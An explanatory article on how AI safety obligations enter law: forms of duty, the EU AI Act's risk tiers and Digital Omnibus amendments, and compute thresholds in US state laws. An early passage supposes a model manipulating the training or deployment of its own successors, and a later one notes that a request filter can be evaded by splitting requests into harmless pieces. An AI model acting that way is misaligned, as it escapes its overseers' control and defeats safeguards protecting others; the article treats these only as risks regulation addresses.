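# How AI safety obligations are written into regulation, standards and licensing

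## What it means to write AI safety into law

AI safety law consists of the statutes, regulations and standards that require people who build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to guard against the harm those systems can cause. Until the mid-2020s, the companies behind the most capable systems mostly decided for themselves what to test, what to publish and when to hold a product back, and governments asked them for voluntary commitments. The European Union's AI Act turned some of these matters into legal duties in 2024, and US states began to do the same in September 2025.

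"Safety" here covers accidents, misuse and loss of control. In an accident, nobody intends the harm. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) describes a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving car killed a woman crossing a dark street. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never settled on whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else. The human on board, who was supposed to take over if the system failed, was allegedly watching television on her phone. In misuse, a person uses a working system for a harmful purpose, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a bank. In loss of control, the system acts in a way its operators did not intend and cannot readily stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) describes one version that the AI developer Anthropic now plans for, in which a model with wide access to sensitive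 assets could manipulate the training or deployment of its own successors.

Laws differ in which harms they cover. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six US state bills with European and voluntary rules for the most capable models. All the state bills cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and serious crimes that an AI system commits with little human control, and most also cover loss of control. The European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

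### From a technical aim to a legal duty

A *safety obligation* is a legal duty on a developer or user of AI to prevent, limit, test for or report harm. It needs somebody who owes it, somebody who checks it, and a consequence for breach. A technical aim, such as "the model should not help people break into computers", lacks these. Engineers can pursue it by degrees and change the target when they learn something, and nobody breaks the law by falling short. California's SB 53 has all three elements of an obligation. According to Brookings, in *What is California's AI safety law?*, large developers owe the duties, the state's emergency services office receives reports of critical incidents, and the attorney general can pursue penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

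Lawmakers must choose whom a safety law binds, who checks compliance and what happens after a violation. One company trains a model, another builds it into a product, and a third party types in the request. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only developers, while an earlier California bill, SB 1047, also covered firms that supply computing power, as CSIS notes. An agency, an auditor or a court can check compliance. A violation may lead to a fine, damages or an order to withdraw the product.

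A legal duty also has to be clear enough for a court to decide whether a developer complied. A researcher can report that a model is probably below some danger threshold, but the law needs a threshold defined well enough that someone can determine where it lies. For AI, defining it is often the hardest part of the drafting.

### Five forms of duty

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) offer a way to sort such duties by the stage they regulate. An organisation plans, acts and then produces results, and a rule can apply to any of these stages.

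A *prescriptive* duty governs the firm's actions by specifying the method, such as installing certain equipment or following certain steps. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a rule that a chatbot must answer any request for instructions on self-harm with details of a crisis line. A *performance-based* duty specifies the result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. For example, a car's brakes must pass the standard braking test, whether or not AI helps to operate them.

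A *management-based* duty applies to planning. The firm must identify its own risks, write procedures for controlling them, and correct the procedures when they fail. Food safety is an example. Inspectors at US meat plants look at and smell carcasses, a method nicknamed "poke and sniff" that is little use against bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules that require each plant to map its process, list the hazards at every stage, find the "critical control points" where it can remove or reduce a hazard, and set a limit for each point. The plant must monitor those points and record what it does when a reading crosses the limit. The department does not approve the plan in advance, but its inspectors can read the plan and records, take samples, and later find the plant in violation if the plan was inadequate or the plant shipped contaminated food.

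A *disclosure* duty obliges the firm to tell others something, such as by publishing test results, labelling a product or reporting an accident. Coglianese and Lazer do not count it as a separate form. They treat disclosure as a goal when its purpose is to inform the public, and a regulator might reach that goal by prescribing the wording of a label. When the purpose is to make managers look at their own numbers, they call it an elementary kind of management rule. For AI, disclosure deserves its own category because the new state laws rely so heavily on publication.

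*Liability* applies after harm has occurred. A victim sues, and a court orders compensation if the developer failed in a duty of care. Lawyers call this *ex post* regulation, as opposed to *ex ante* rules, which apply whether or not anyone has been harmed. Digital technology developed largely under the ex post approach. According to *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023), legislators around the world exempted internet services from liability until an actual breach, such as knowingly hosting illegal material, and kept heavy advance controls for exceptions like nuclear technology and human cloning. The argument for treating AI differently is that advance rules can prevent an injury, while a lawsuit can only compensate for it. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) draws this argument from several legal scholars.

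Licensing can fall into more than one of these categories. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) groups it with prescriptive rules because a firm must obtain authorisation before offering anything for sale. But the authority can make that authorisation depend on a method, a result or a plan.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice among these forms depends on what a regulator can find out at reasonable cost. If it can measure the harmful output, a performance rule will work, and firms will look for the cheapest way to comply. If firms resemble one another and their technology is stable, the regulator can identify a good method once and prescribe it to all of them. Where outputs are hard to measure and firms differ or keep changing, neither approach works well. A management rule then works better, because it leaves decisions to the people who know most about the risks.

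Coglianese and Crum put AI in that last position. This seems right for AI as a whole, since a skin-cancer detector and a film recommender have little in common. The case is less clear for *frontier models*, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers only five to eight companies, and their products are broadly alike, so a regulator could conceivably prescribe the same few methods for all of them. The obstacle is that models change quickly, and a safeguard that worked on last year's model may fail on this year's. Coglianese and Crum do accept targeted prescriptive rules where good practice is obvious.

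They also cite evidence that management rules can work. Toxic air pollution fell in US states that required firms to plan how to prevent it, and foodborne illness fell after the food-safety rules took effect. But both harms are common enough to measure. Nobody can test rules on catastrophic AI misuse in the same way, because the data would have to come from the catastrophes the rules are meant to prevent.

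### One risk under five rules

Suppose a developer has trained a general-purpose model that can find flaws in widely used software and write code to exploit them. Someone with no training in computer security could use it to shut down a hospital's network. Models with the underlying skill exist. CSIS recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which reportedly could find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. A legislature trying to reduce this danger could write any of these duties.

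| Form | The duty in one sentence | What the enforcer must know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prescriptive | A developer must screen every request with a specified filter that blocks help in writing attack code. | Which filter works, and whether the developer is running it |
| Performance-based | A developer must not release a model that raises untrained people's success rate at breaking into a standard test network by more than five percentage points. | How to measure the rise, and how much of a rise is tolerable |
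| Management-based | A developer must assess how its model could help an untrained attacker, adopt safeguards, test them and correct them when they fail. | What competent risk management looks like, and whether the firm practises it |
| Disclosure | A developer must publish its cyberattack test results and report serious attacks in which its model played a part. | Whether the reports are true and complete |
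| Liability | A developer that failed to take reasonable care must pay for the damage when its model helps an attacker. | Whether the model contributed to this attack, and whether reasonable care would have prevented it |

The filter rule is easy to enforce, since an inspector need only confirm that the filter is running, but it is much harder to write well. Hospital staff testing their own defences ask for much the same code as an intruder does, so a crude filter blocks them too, while the intruder can get past it by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces. Once the law requires a particular filter, the developer also has little reason to invent a better one, which is Coglianese and Lazer's general criticism of prescribed technology.

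The five-point ceiling leaves the developer free to choose its safeguards, but compliance is hard to measure. In a hypothetical trial, 100 untrained people attack the test network with the model's help and another 100 attack it without. Nine succeed with the model and two without, a rise of seven points, which is over the ceiling. But with groups of that size, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 13 points, so a regulator could not tell from the trial whether the developer broke the law. Narrowing the margin of error to two points either way would take nearly a thousand people in each group.

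Anthropic (2026) describes a real case of this problem involving biological risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high. The company then supported an extensive laboratory trial. The results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models become available before such long studies finish. Even with a clear result, the regulator would have to decide how success against a test network relates to attacks on real ones, and justify a limit of five points rather than two or ten.

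The management duty leaves those choices to the developer, whose plan has to cover routes to harm that a single rule would miss. A filter on the company's own servers does not work if a thief copies the model's *weights*, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and runs them elsewhere. The regulator must judge whether the plan is competent and whether anyone follows it. Coglianese and Lazer expect firms to neglect costly plans unless the regulator can enforce them, and that power depends largely on how the law is written. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, for example, requires firms to plan how to use less of them and to have a state-authorised planner certify the plan, but does not require firms to carry it out. Outside review may help. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a reviewer might have asked for more night-time testing before the Arizona crash, though that is a guess.

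Disclosure rules are the easiest for a regulator to set up, because it only has to list what developers must reveal and doesn't need a view on filters or ceilings. Enforcing them is harder, because it is hard to tell a selective report from an honest one without access to the test records or to employees willing to talk. Full publication can also help attackers if it reveals which methods worked, so lawmakers have to decide which details go only to the regulator.

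Liability does not require a regulator to know anything in advance. Instead, a court has to establish responsibility after the harm, which can be difficult. Police may never find the attacker, the developer holds the usage logs, and the attacker might have succeeded without the model. Still, the prospect of paying damages gives a developer a reason to take care beforehand. Coglianese and Lazer observe that liability is sometimes inadequate by itself, and scholars disagree about how far it suffices for AI.

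A single statute can combine several of these forms. The EU AI Act bans some uses, sets standards for the statistical properties of certain training data, and requires a "continuous iterative process" of risk management for high-risk systems.

### From promises to statutes

Governments began by seeking voluntary promises from companies. On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted a set of commitments. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) included security testing before release, partly by independent experts, protection of unreleased model weights, and public reports on what the systems can and cannot do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until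 regulation covering the same issues came into force.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence of compliance. The average score was 54 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13 per cent. On the security of model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The scores reflect only what companies disclosed, and a firm may protect its weights well but have good reason not to publish how. But the commitments carried no penalty and nobody had set up a way to monitor them, so outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept its promises.

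The next round was stricter on paper. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including one from China and two from the United Arab Emirates, accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish a *safety framework*, a written plan for finding, measuring and reducing severe risks from its models. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. As a last resort, the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them. An undated tally by the model-testing non-profit METR, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists 12 companies with a published framework and six signatories without one. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the deal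 in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but added that it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

Some of those measures were already close:

- **1 August 2024:** the EU AI Act enters into force, with duties that grow with the risk a system poses.
- **September 2024:** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down.
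- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework.
- **December 2025:** New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act, which has a similar core.
- **By June 2026:** Illinois approves SB 315, which adds compulsory evaluation by an outside party.

The US federal government had not followed by then. CSIS reports that an executive order of June 2026 invited companies to give the government access to their models before release but did not require it.

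The statutes took much of their content from safety promises that companies had already made. Anthropic published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar ones. Williams and Freund trace SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules for general-purpose models back to these documents. The earlier version of Anthropic's policy implied that the company would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable, though an escape clause let it relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, saying that a developer who pauses alone falls behind less careful rivals. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then came to prefer it to a pledge the company would not have kept. They add that if the problem is that no company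 can pause alone without falling behind, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for rules that bind everyone. Anthropic could withdraw its pledge by publishing a new document, but its statutory duties, which it covers in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, remain until a legislature or a court removes them.

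## Duties that depend on what a system is used for

The EU AI Act bases most of its duties on what a system is used for, and the duties get stricter as the risk grows. Article 3, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so a common minor injury and a rare fatal one can count as similar risks. The legislature sorted whole categories of use into four tiers in advance, rather than having officials work out probability and severity for each product.

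| Tier | Examples | Main duty | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Scoring people on their social behaviour; reading employees' emotions | Nobody may sell a system for this or use it this way | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk | Ranking job applicants; controlling a medical device | The provider must meet detailed requirements before sale and afterwards | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
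| Transparency | Chatbots; deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with a machine or looking at AI-made content | 2 August 2026 |
| The rest | Spam filters; video games | None specific to the system | – |

The European Commission (2025) cites an estimate, made while it was preparing the law, that 85 per cent of AI systems would fall into the last tier.

The same software can belong to different tiers depending on its use. The Act bans employers from using software that infers emotions from the faces of their staff, except for medical or safety reasons, but treats such software as high-risk in most other settings. A system can also carry duties from two tiers at once. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk, and applicants must also be told that they are talking to a machine.

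The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act from 27 July 2026. Among other changes, from 2 December 2026 it banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

### How a system becomes high-risk

The *provider*, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, must classify it before putting it on the EU market. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses it professionally. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify as high-risk.

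The EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first concerns products covered by the existing EU laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product. The second case covers specific uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections.

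Classification depends on the *intended purpose*, the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Keeping a person in charge of the final decision does not change it. A provider of an Annex III system can still escape the tier under Article 6(3) if the system does one of four modest jobs:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for;
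- an improvement to work that a person has already finished, such as flagging contradictions in a report;
- a search for patterns in past decisions, such as anomalies in a teacher's grading;
- preparation for a later assessment, such as finding the legal provisions that a benefits officer will need.

None of these exemptions applies to a system that profiles people by automatically processing personal data to evaluate their performance, health, reliability or behaviour.

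The European Commission allows no separate inquiry into how dangerous a system is. A provider qualifies for an exemption by meeting one of the four conditions, and proving that its product is harmless is neither necessary nor sufficient. This makes classification easy and fairly predictable, but the tiers are rigid. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports two criticisms from legal scholars. Ebers objects that the categories are inflexible and that providers largely certify themselves, and Wachter blames industry lobbying for the breadth of the Article 6(3) exemptions. The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses without a new statute, which partly answers the complaint about rigidity, though a new use may still do harm for some time before it is listed.

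### A tool that screens job applicants

A tool that scores applicants' CVs against a job description and shows a recruiter the top five closely matches one of the European Commission's examples of a high-risk system. The recruiter may overrule the ranking, but it still influences who gets an interview. Scoring people's suitability is also profiling, so no exemption applies. Small changes to the product would change its classification. Software that only converts CVs into a common file format may be exempt as preparatory. A program that drafts a job description from qualifications chosen by a recruiter is exempt, but one that chooses the qualifications itself is not.

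The firm must now satisfy Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows their text with the latest changes marked.

| Article | Subject | What the firm has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | Risk management | Identify foreseeable harms, such as rejecting good applicants who have career gaps; reduce them; repeat this throughout the product's life |
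| 10 | Data | Check that training and test data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and look for bias |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Record how the tool works and how it meets the requirements |
| 12 | Logging | Build the tool to record events automatically, so that someone can trace a faulty ranking |
| 13 | Instructions | Tell employers how accurate the tool is and where it fails |
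| 14 | Human oversight | Design it so that a recruiter can understand, ignore or override a score |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and keep it there |

Most of these duties are what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based, so the firm decides for itself how much is enough. Suppose the tool shortlists 30 of every 100 men who apply and 20 of every 100 equally qualified women. Article 10 requires the firm to look for such a bias and act on it. No article specifies how large a gap makes the tool unfit for sale, although ordinary discrimination law still applies to the employer.

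Levy and Perl find that none of the major AI frameworks they examine puts a number on acceptable risk. They propose that a public authority set a permitted probability of failure and a range of operating conditions. A statistical test would then put an upper bound on the system's real failure rate, which would determine whether the system passes. They demonstrate the method on an automatic braking system, where a failure is easy to recognise. The method would be harder to apply to hiring tools, because the testers would first have to agree on which applicants the tool had ranked wrongly.

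Article 17 also requires a *quality management system*, a set of written procedures for design, testing, data handling and incident reports, with named people responsible for them. The product must then undergo a *conformity assessment*, which checks that it meets the legal requirements before sale. For a hiring tool, the firm does this assessment itself. It compares its own records with the Act, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and enters the tool in an EU database. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently need an outside assessor.

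After the sale, the firm must collect data on how the tool performs and correct faults. It must report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority, normally within 15 days of learning of it. Serious incidents include breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights, so the duty can cover discrimination as well as physical injury. The employer must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the tool, keep the logs that it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the tool. The authority can inspect any of this, but usually only once the tool is in use.

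### An AI component in an insulin pump

An insulin pump with an AI component that stops delivery when it predicts a dangerous fall in the patient's blood sugar is in the high-risk tier under Annex I. The AI counts as a safety component because its purpose is to protect the patient's health, and EU medical-device law requires the pump to be assessed before sale by a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has designated to inspect products.

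The European Union's Omnibus narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI that serves only convenience, efficiency, performance or similar ends, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. An AI feature that arranges the menus on the pump's screen would normally be excluded. A feature that extends battery life is a safety component if a fault in it could stop the pump, even though it seems to serve only performance.

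The notified body examines the pump once, against both medical-device law and the AI Act. Bodies that already inspect medical devices can also assess them under the AI Act if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. Once the pump is on sale, the national medical-device authority supervises it. The maker reports injuries under medical-device law and makes a separate AI Act report only when an incident breaches fundamental rights.

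An outside body therefore checks the pump before anyone uses it, while the hiring firm checks itself. This is partly because medical devices already had independent inspectors and hiring software did not, and partly because a faulty pump can kill. But a pump failure tends to leave a patient with symptoms and a device to examine, whereas a biased hiring tool can turn away thousands of people, none of whom learns why. Because this harm is so hard to detect afterwards, there is reason to check more beforehand.

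### One law for every sector, or rules for each product

A cross-sector law such as the AI Act reaches uses that no product regulator covers, and it gives a term like "human oversight" the same meaning in a bank as in a hospital. It also creates overlap wherever a regulator already exists. Annex I deals with this overlap by splitting products into two sections. The AI Act and the product law both apply to products in Section A, such as the insulin pump. For products in Section B, such as aircraft and cars, almost only the product law applies, but its rule-makers have to include the AI Act's requirements when they write new rules.

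The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B to avoid overlaps. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, a manufacturer that makes both a machine and its AI safety component will no longer need a separate assessment for each law. To provide equal protection, the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law. These requirements do not exist yet, but they must apply by 2 August 2028.

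Differences between regimes matter most when software changes after approval. A lift changes little after inspection, but a provider can retrain an AI system every month. Under the AI Act, a *substantial modification* requires a new conformity assessment. Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn, if the provider specified the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them.

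The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a fuller version of this exception to medical devices. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the agency approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. The plan describes each intended change, how the company will make and test it, and its likely effect on safety. For example, a company whose software detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new hospitals. If the plan required the new version to find at least 92 per cent of the strokes in a fixed test set, the company could release any version that met this threshold without another application. A version that also looked for tumours would fall outside the plan and need fresh review.

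Aviation is stricter. Levy and Perl give the standard for a safety-critical function such as flight control as no more than one failure in a billion working hours. Testing alone cannot establish such a rate, because 95 per cent confidence would require about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous running. Aviation's conventional methods check software against a precise specification, but a neural network learns from data rather than following rules that an engineer wrote. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report that engineers have fitted machine learning into the conventional process only up to level C, the middle of a five-level scale on which level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic.

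Their own work concerns a system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision. A table already gives the correct advice for every situation, but the full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and current aircraft computers have a few hundred megabytes of memory. A neural network can compress the table but gets some answers wrong, and a wrong answer could steer one aircraft towards another. The researchers therefore ran the network on every entry in a simplified version of the table and stored the correct answers for the entries it got wrong. The best networks got at least 97 per cent of entries right. In flight, the system checks the stored answers first and uses the network only if the situation is not among them.

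The guarantee covers only the points in the table, and the tables for the full system are up to 10,000 times larger. The method also requires the right answer for every input, which nobody has for a CV or a conversation. If the developer retrains the network, it makes errors on different inputs, so somebody has to repeat the whole check and rebuild the list.

Carmakers, by contrast, expect to update cars already on the road. UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU applies, requires a manufacturer to run an approved system for managing software updates. If an update affects anything already approved, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority, which may require a new or extended approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the federal regulator relies heavily on crash reports and recalls. In November 2023, the driverless-taxi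 company Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their software after one of them dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

Planning a change in advance saves time without giving up much scrutiny only if the maker can describe the change and knows how to test it. This is realistic for a stroke detector that will be trained on more scans, but much less so for a product built on a general-purpose model, because the supplier may replace the whole model within months and find out only afterwards what the new one can do.

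### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. The Omnibus postponed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. The European Union explained that the technical standards meant to show firms how to comply and the national authorities meant to supervise those firms were behind schedule, and that keeping the old dates would have raised costs by more than it thought justified. The Commission was also late with its classification guidelines, which Article 6 required it to publish by 2 February 2026. The draft appeared on 19 May.

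Some duties also became lighter. Providers and deployers had to ensure their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now need only take measures to support it. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must identify where existing product laws protect people at least as well as the AI Act, so that firms can follow only the product laws on those points. But *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, says it is misleading to describe the Act simply as delayed, because nothing already in force was rolled back and the list of prohibited practices grew from eight to ten.

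In a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the EU's data-protection authorities raised concerns about the postponement in the original proposal. They also opposed its plan to stop registering systems that providers had exempted under Article 6(3), arguing that this would reduce accountability and tempt providers to claim the exemption wrongly. The final law kept the registration duty in a reduced form.

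The delay also has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Until then, the provider can keep selling new units of the same model. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, but private ones have no such deadline. A hiring tool launched in October 2027 could therefore avoid the requirements for years, and its maker would have a reason to put off a major redesign, even one that made the tool fairer. Waiting for standards is defensible, because firms cannot sensibly prepare for requirements that nobody has explained, but it is harder to justify keeping products launched during the wait exempt after the standards arrive.

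### When a low-risk label proves wrong

Suppose a vendor declares its recruitment software exempt because the software only sorts degrees into standard categories. But it also writes a short profile of each applicant's strengths, and recruiters use the profiles to decide whom to interview. The European Commission would treat the software as high-risk because the profiles affect who reaches the next stage. The vendor could not avoid this by splitting the product into separate modules that extract skills, compare them and sort the results. If the combined output influences the decision, the modules count as one system. The same rule applies to AI agents that pass work to one another.

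A vendor can claim the exemption without prior approval from any authority. It writes down its reasons, registers the system and starts selling. A market surveillance authority that suspects a mistake can demand the written reasons, reclassify the system and order the vendor to comply. It can also fine a vendor that misclassified its system to evade the rules.

But the authority first has to notice a doubtful exemption. A rejected applicant sees only the rejection, and the right to an explanation of an AI-assisted decision applies only to high-risk systems. The public database could help journalists and researchers find doubtful cases, but the Omnibus removed from each entry the countries where the system is on sale and the summary of why the provider considers it exempt. Readers can still see which of the four conditions the provider relies on.

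Even a successful challenge may come too late for the people the software has already rejected. The vendor had no duty under Article 12 to build in logging, so there may be no records showing whom the software treated unfairly. Requiring basic logs for exempt Annex III systems too would reduce this problem at modest cost.

### A system with no fixed use

The idea of an intended purpose comes from product-safety law, as CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* points out. It fits a general-purpose chatbot badly because a chatbot, unlike a lift, has many uses. The same chatbot can write a poem or rank job applicants, if a manager pastes in 200 CVs and asks for the five best.

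When a manager uses a chatbot to rank job applicants, who carries the high-risk duties depends largely on how the chatbot's provider has described it. According to the European Commission, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show recruiters using the product. If the provider has excluded recruitment clearly and everywhere, the manager's company may have changed the system's purpose, in which case Article 25 makes the company the provider. DLA Piper (2026) warns that this could happen to organisations that use tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT.

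The company would then owe risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for a system it did not build. The Omnibus requires the original provider to help the new provider with documents, known faults and access for testing, but not if the original provider clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The statement that moves the duties to the company can therefore also remove its right to the information it needs to fulfil them. The company's only realistic way to comply may be to keep CVs out of the chatbot, which works if its staff know the rule. Chatbot providers have good reason to exclude every use in Annex III and leave compliance to their customers.

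The new bans on intimate images and child abuse material cover a system even when its provider never intended it to produce them, if its design makes such output foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. This suits general-purpose systems better than a rule based on the provider's intent, because the provider controls the safeguards but cannot control what each user wants.

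Annex III of the EU AI Act has no test for whether a model could help an untrained person attack a hospital's network. The annex classifies systems by their intended purpose, and no provider lists such an attack as one. Foreseeable misuse doesn't count either, because the Act defines it as use outside the intended purpose. The same model would be high-risk if its provider sold it for ranking job applicants. To address the danger of attacks, the EU had to write separate duties that depend on the model itself.

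## Duties that depend on a model's size and capability

The developer of a general-purpose model can test it for dangerous skills, build safeguards into it and protect its weights, which most of its customers cannot do. A model can also pose dangers before its release, because a thief could copy it or the developer's staff could lose control of it. Lawmakers have therefore placed duties on the developers of the most powerful models, regardless of how those models are used.

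Nearly all of these laws identify powerful models by *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, introduced the figure of 10^26 operations that most US bills still use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the order also covered computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had fast enough networking. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take about 12 days to reach 10^26.

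### Working out training compute

The usual estimate is:

**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of *tokens*, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

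For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but only about a third of California's 10^26. The same model would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a real model close to this example.

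When a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula should count only those. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion per token. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the formula's result for 22 billion parameters and about 36 trillion tokens. Counting all 235 billion would give about 5 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU threshold.

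A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips achieved. In one stage of the work that *Thomson* (2026) describes, 16 chips ran for 10,674 seconds at 30 per cent of a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, for a total of 1.15 × 10^20 operations. The project's larger model took about 4.6 × 10^23 operations in all, roughly a twentieth of the EU threshold.

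Outsiders often have neither set of numbers. In those cases, Epoch infers a model's compute from its test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

### Where each law draws the line

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The underlying test is whether the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a provider may argue that its model poses no such risk despite its size. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its test results and number of users. Providers of models above a lower threshold of 10^23 operations have basic documentation and copyright duties, as CSIS notes.

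US state laws leave officials no such discretion. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, the developer is a "large frontier developer" and must publish and follow a safety plan. Smaller developers of frontier models must also publish basic facts about each model and report critical incidents, although CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only companies above the revenue line. The act's fines apply only to large frontier developers.

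| Law or bill | Model trigger | Developer trigger | Who can change the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation | None | The Commission |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Same as California | The legislature |
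| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Same as California | The legislature |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 | None | The government, by decree |
| Michigan HB 4668 (a bill) | More than $5 million spent on computing for the model | More than $100 million spent on computing for models in the past 12 months | The legislature |

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, exempts universities doing academic research. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, and it counted some smaller models as frontier models if the developer had made them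 by *distillation*, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. The final law dropped both the spending threshold and the distillation rule.

### How many models cross each threshold

Contrary to some commentary on these laws, at least one model has exceeded 10^26 operations since February 2025. xAI released Grok-3 that month, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 4.6 × 10^26. Its successor, Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26. CSIS, using Epoch's data from May 2026, counts three models above 10^26: the two Grok models and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 is less certain, because an earlier Epoch list inferred only 6.4 × 10^25 for it from test scores.

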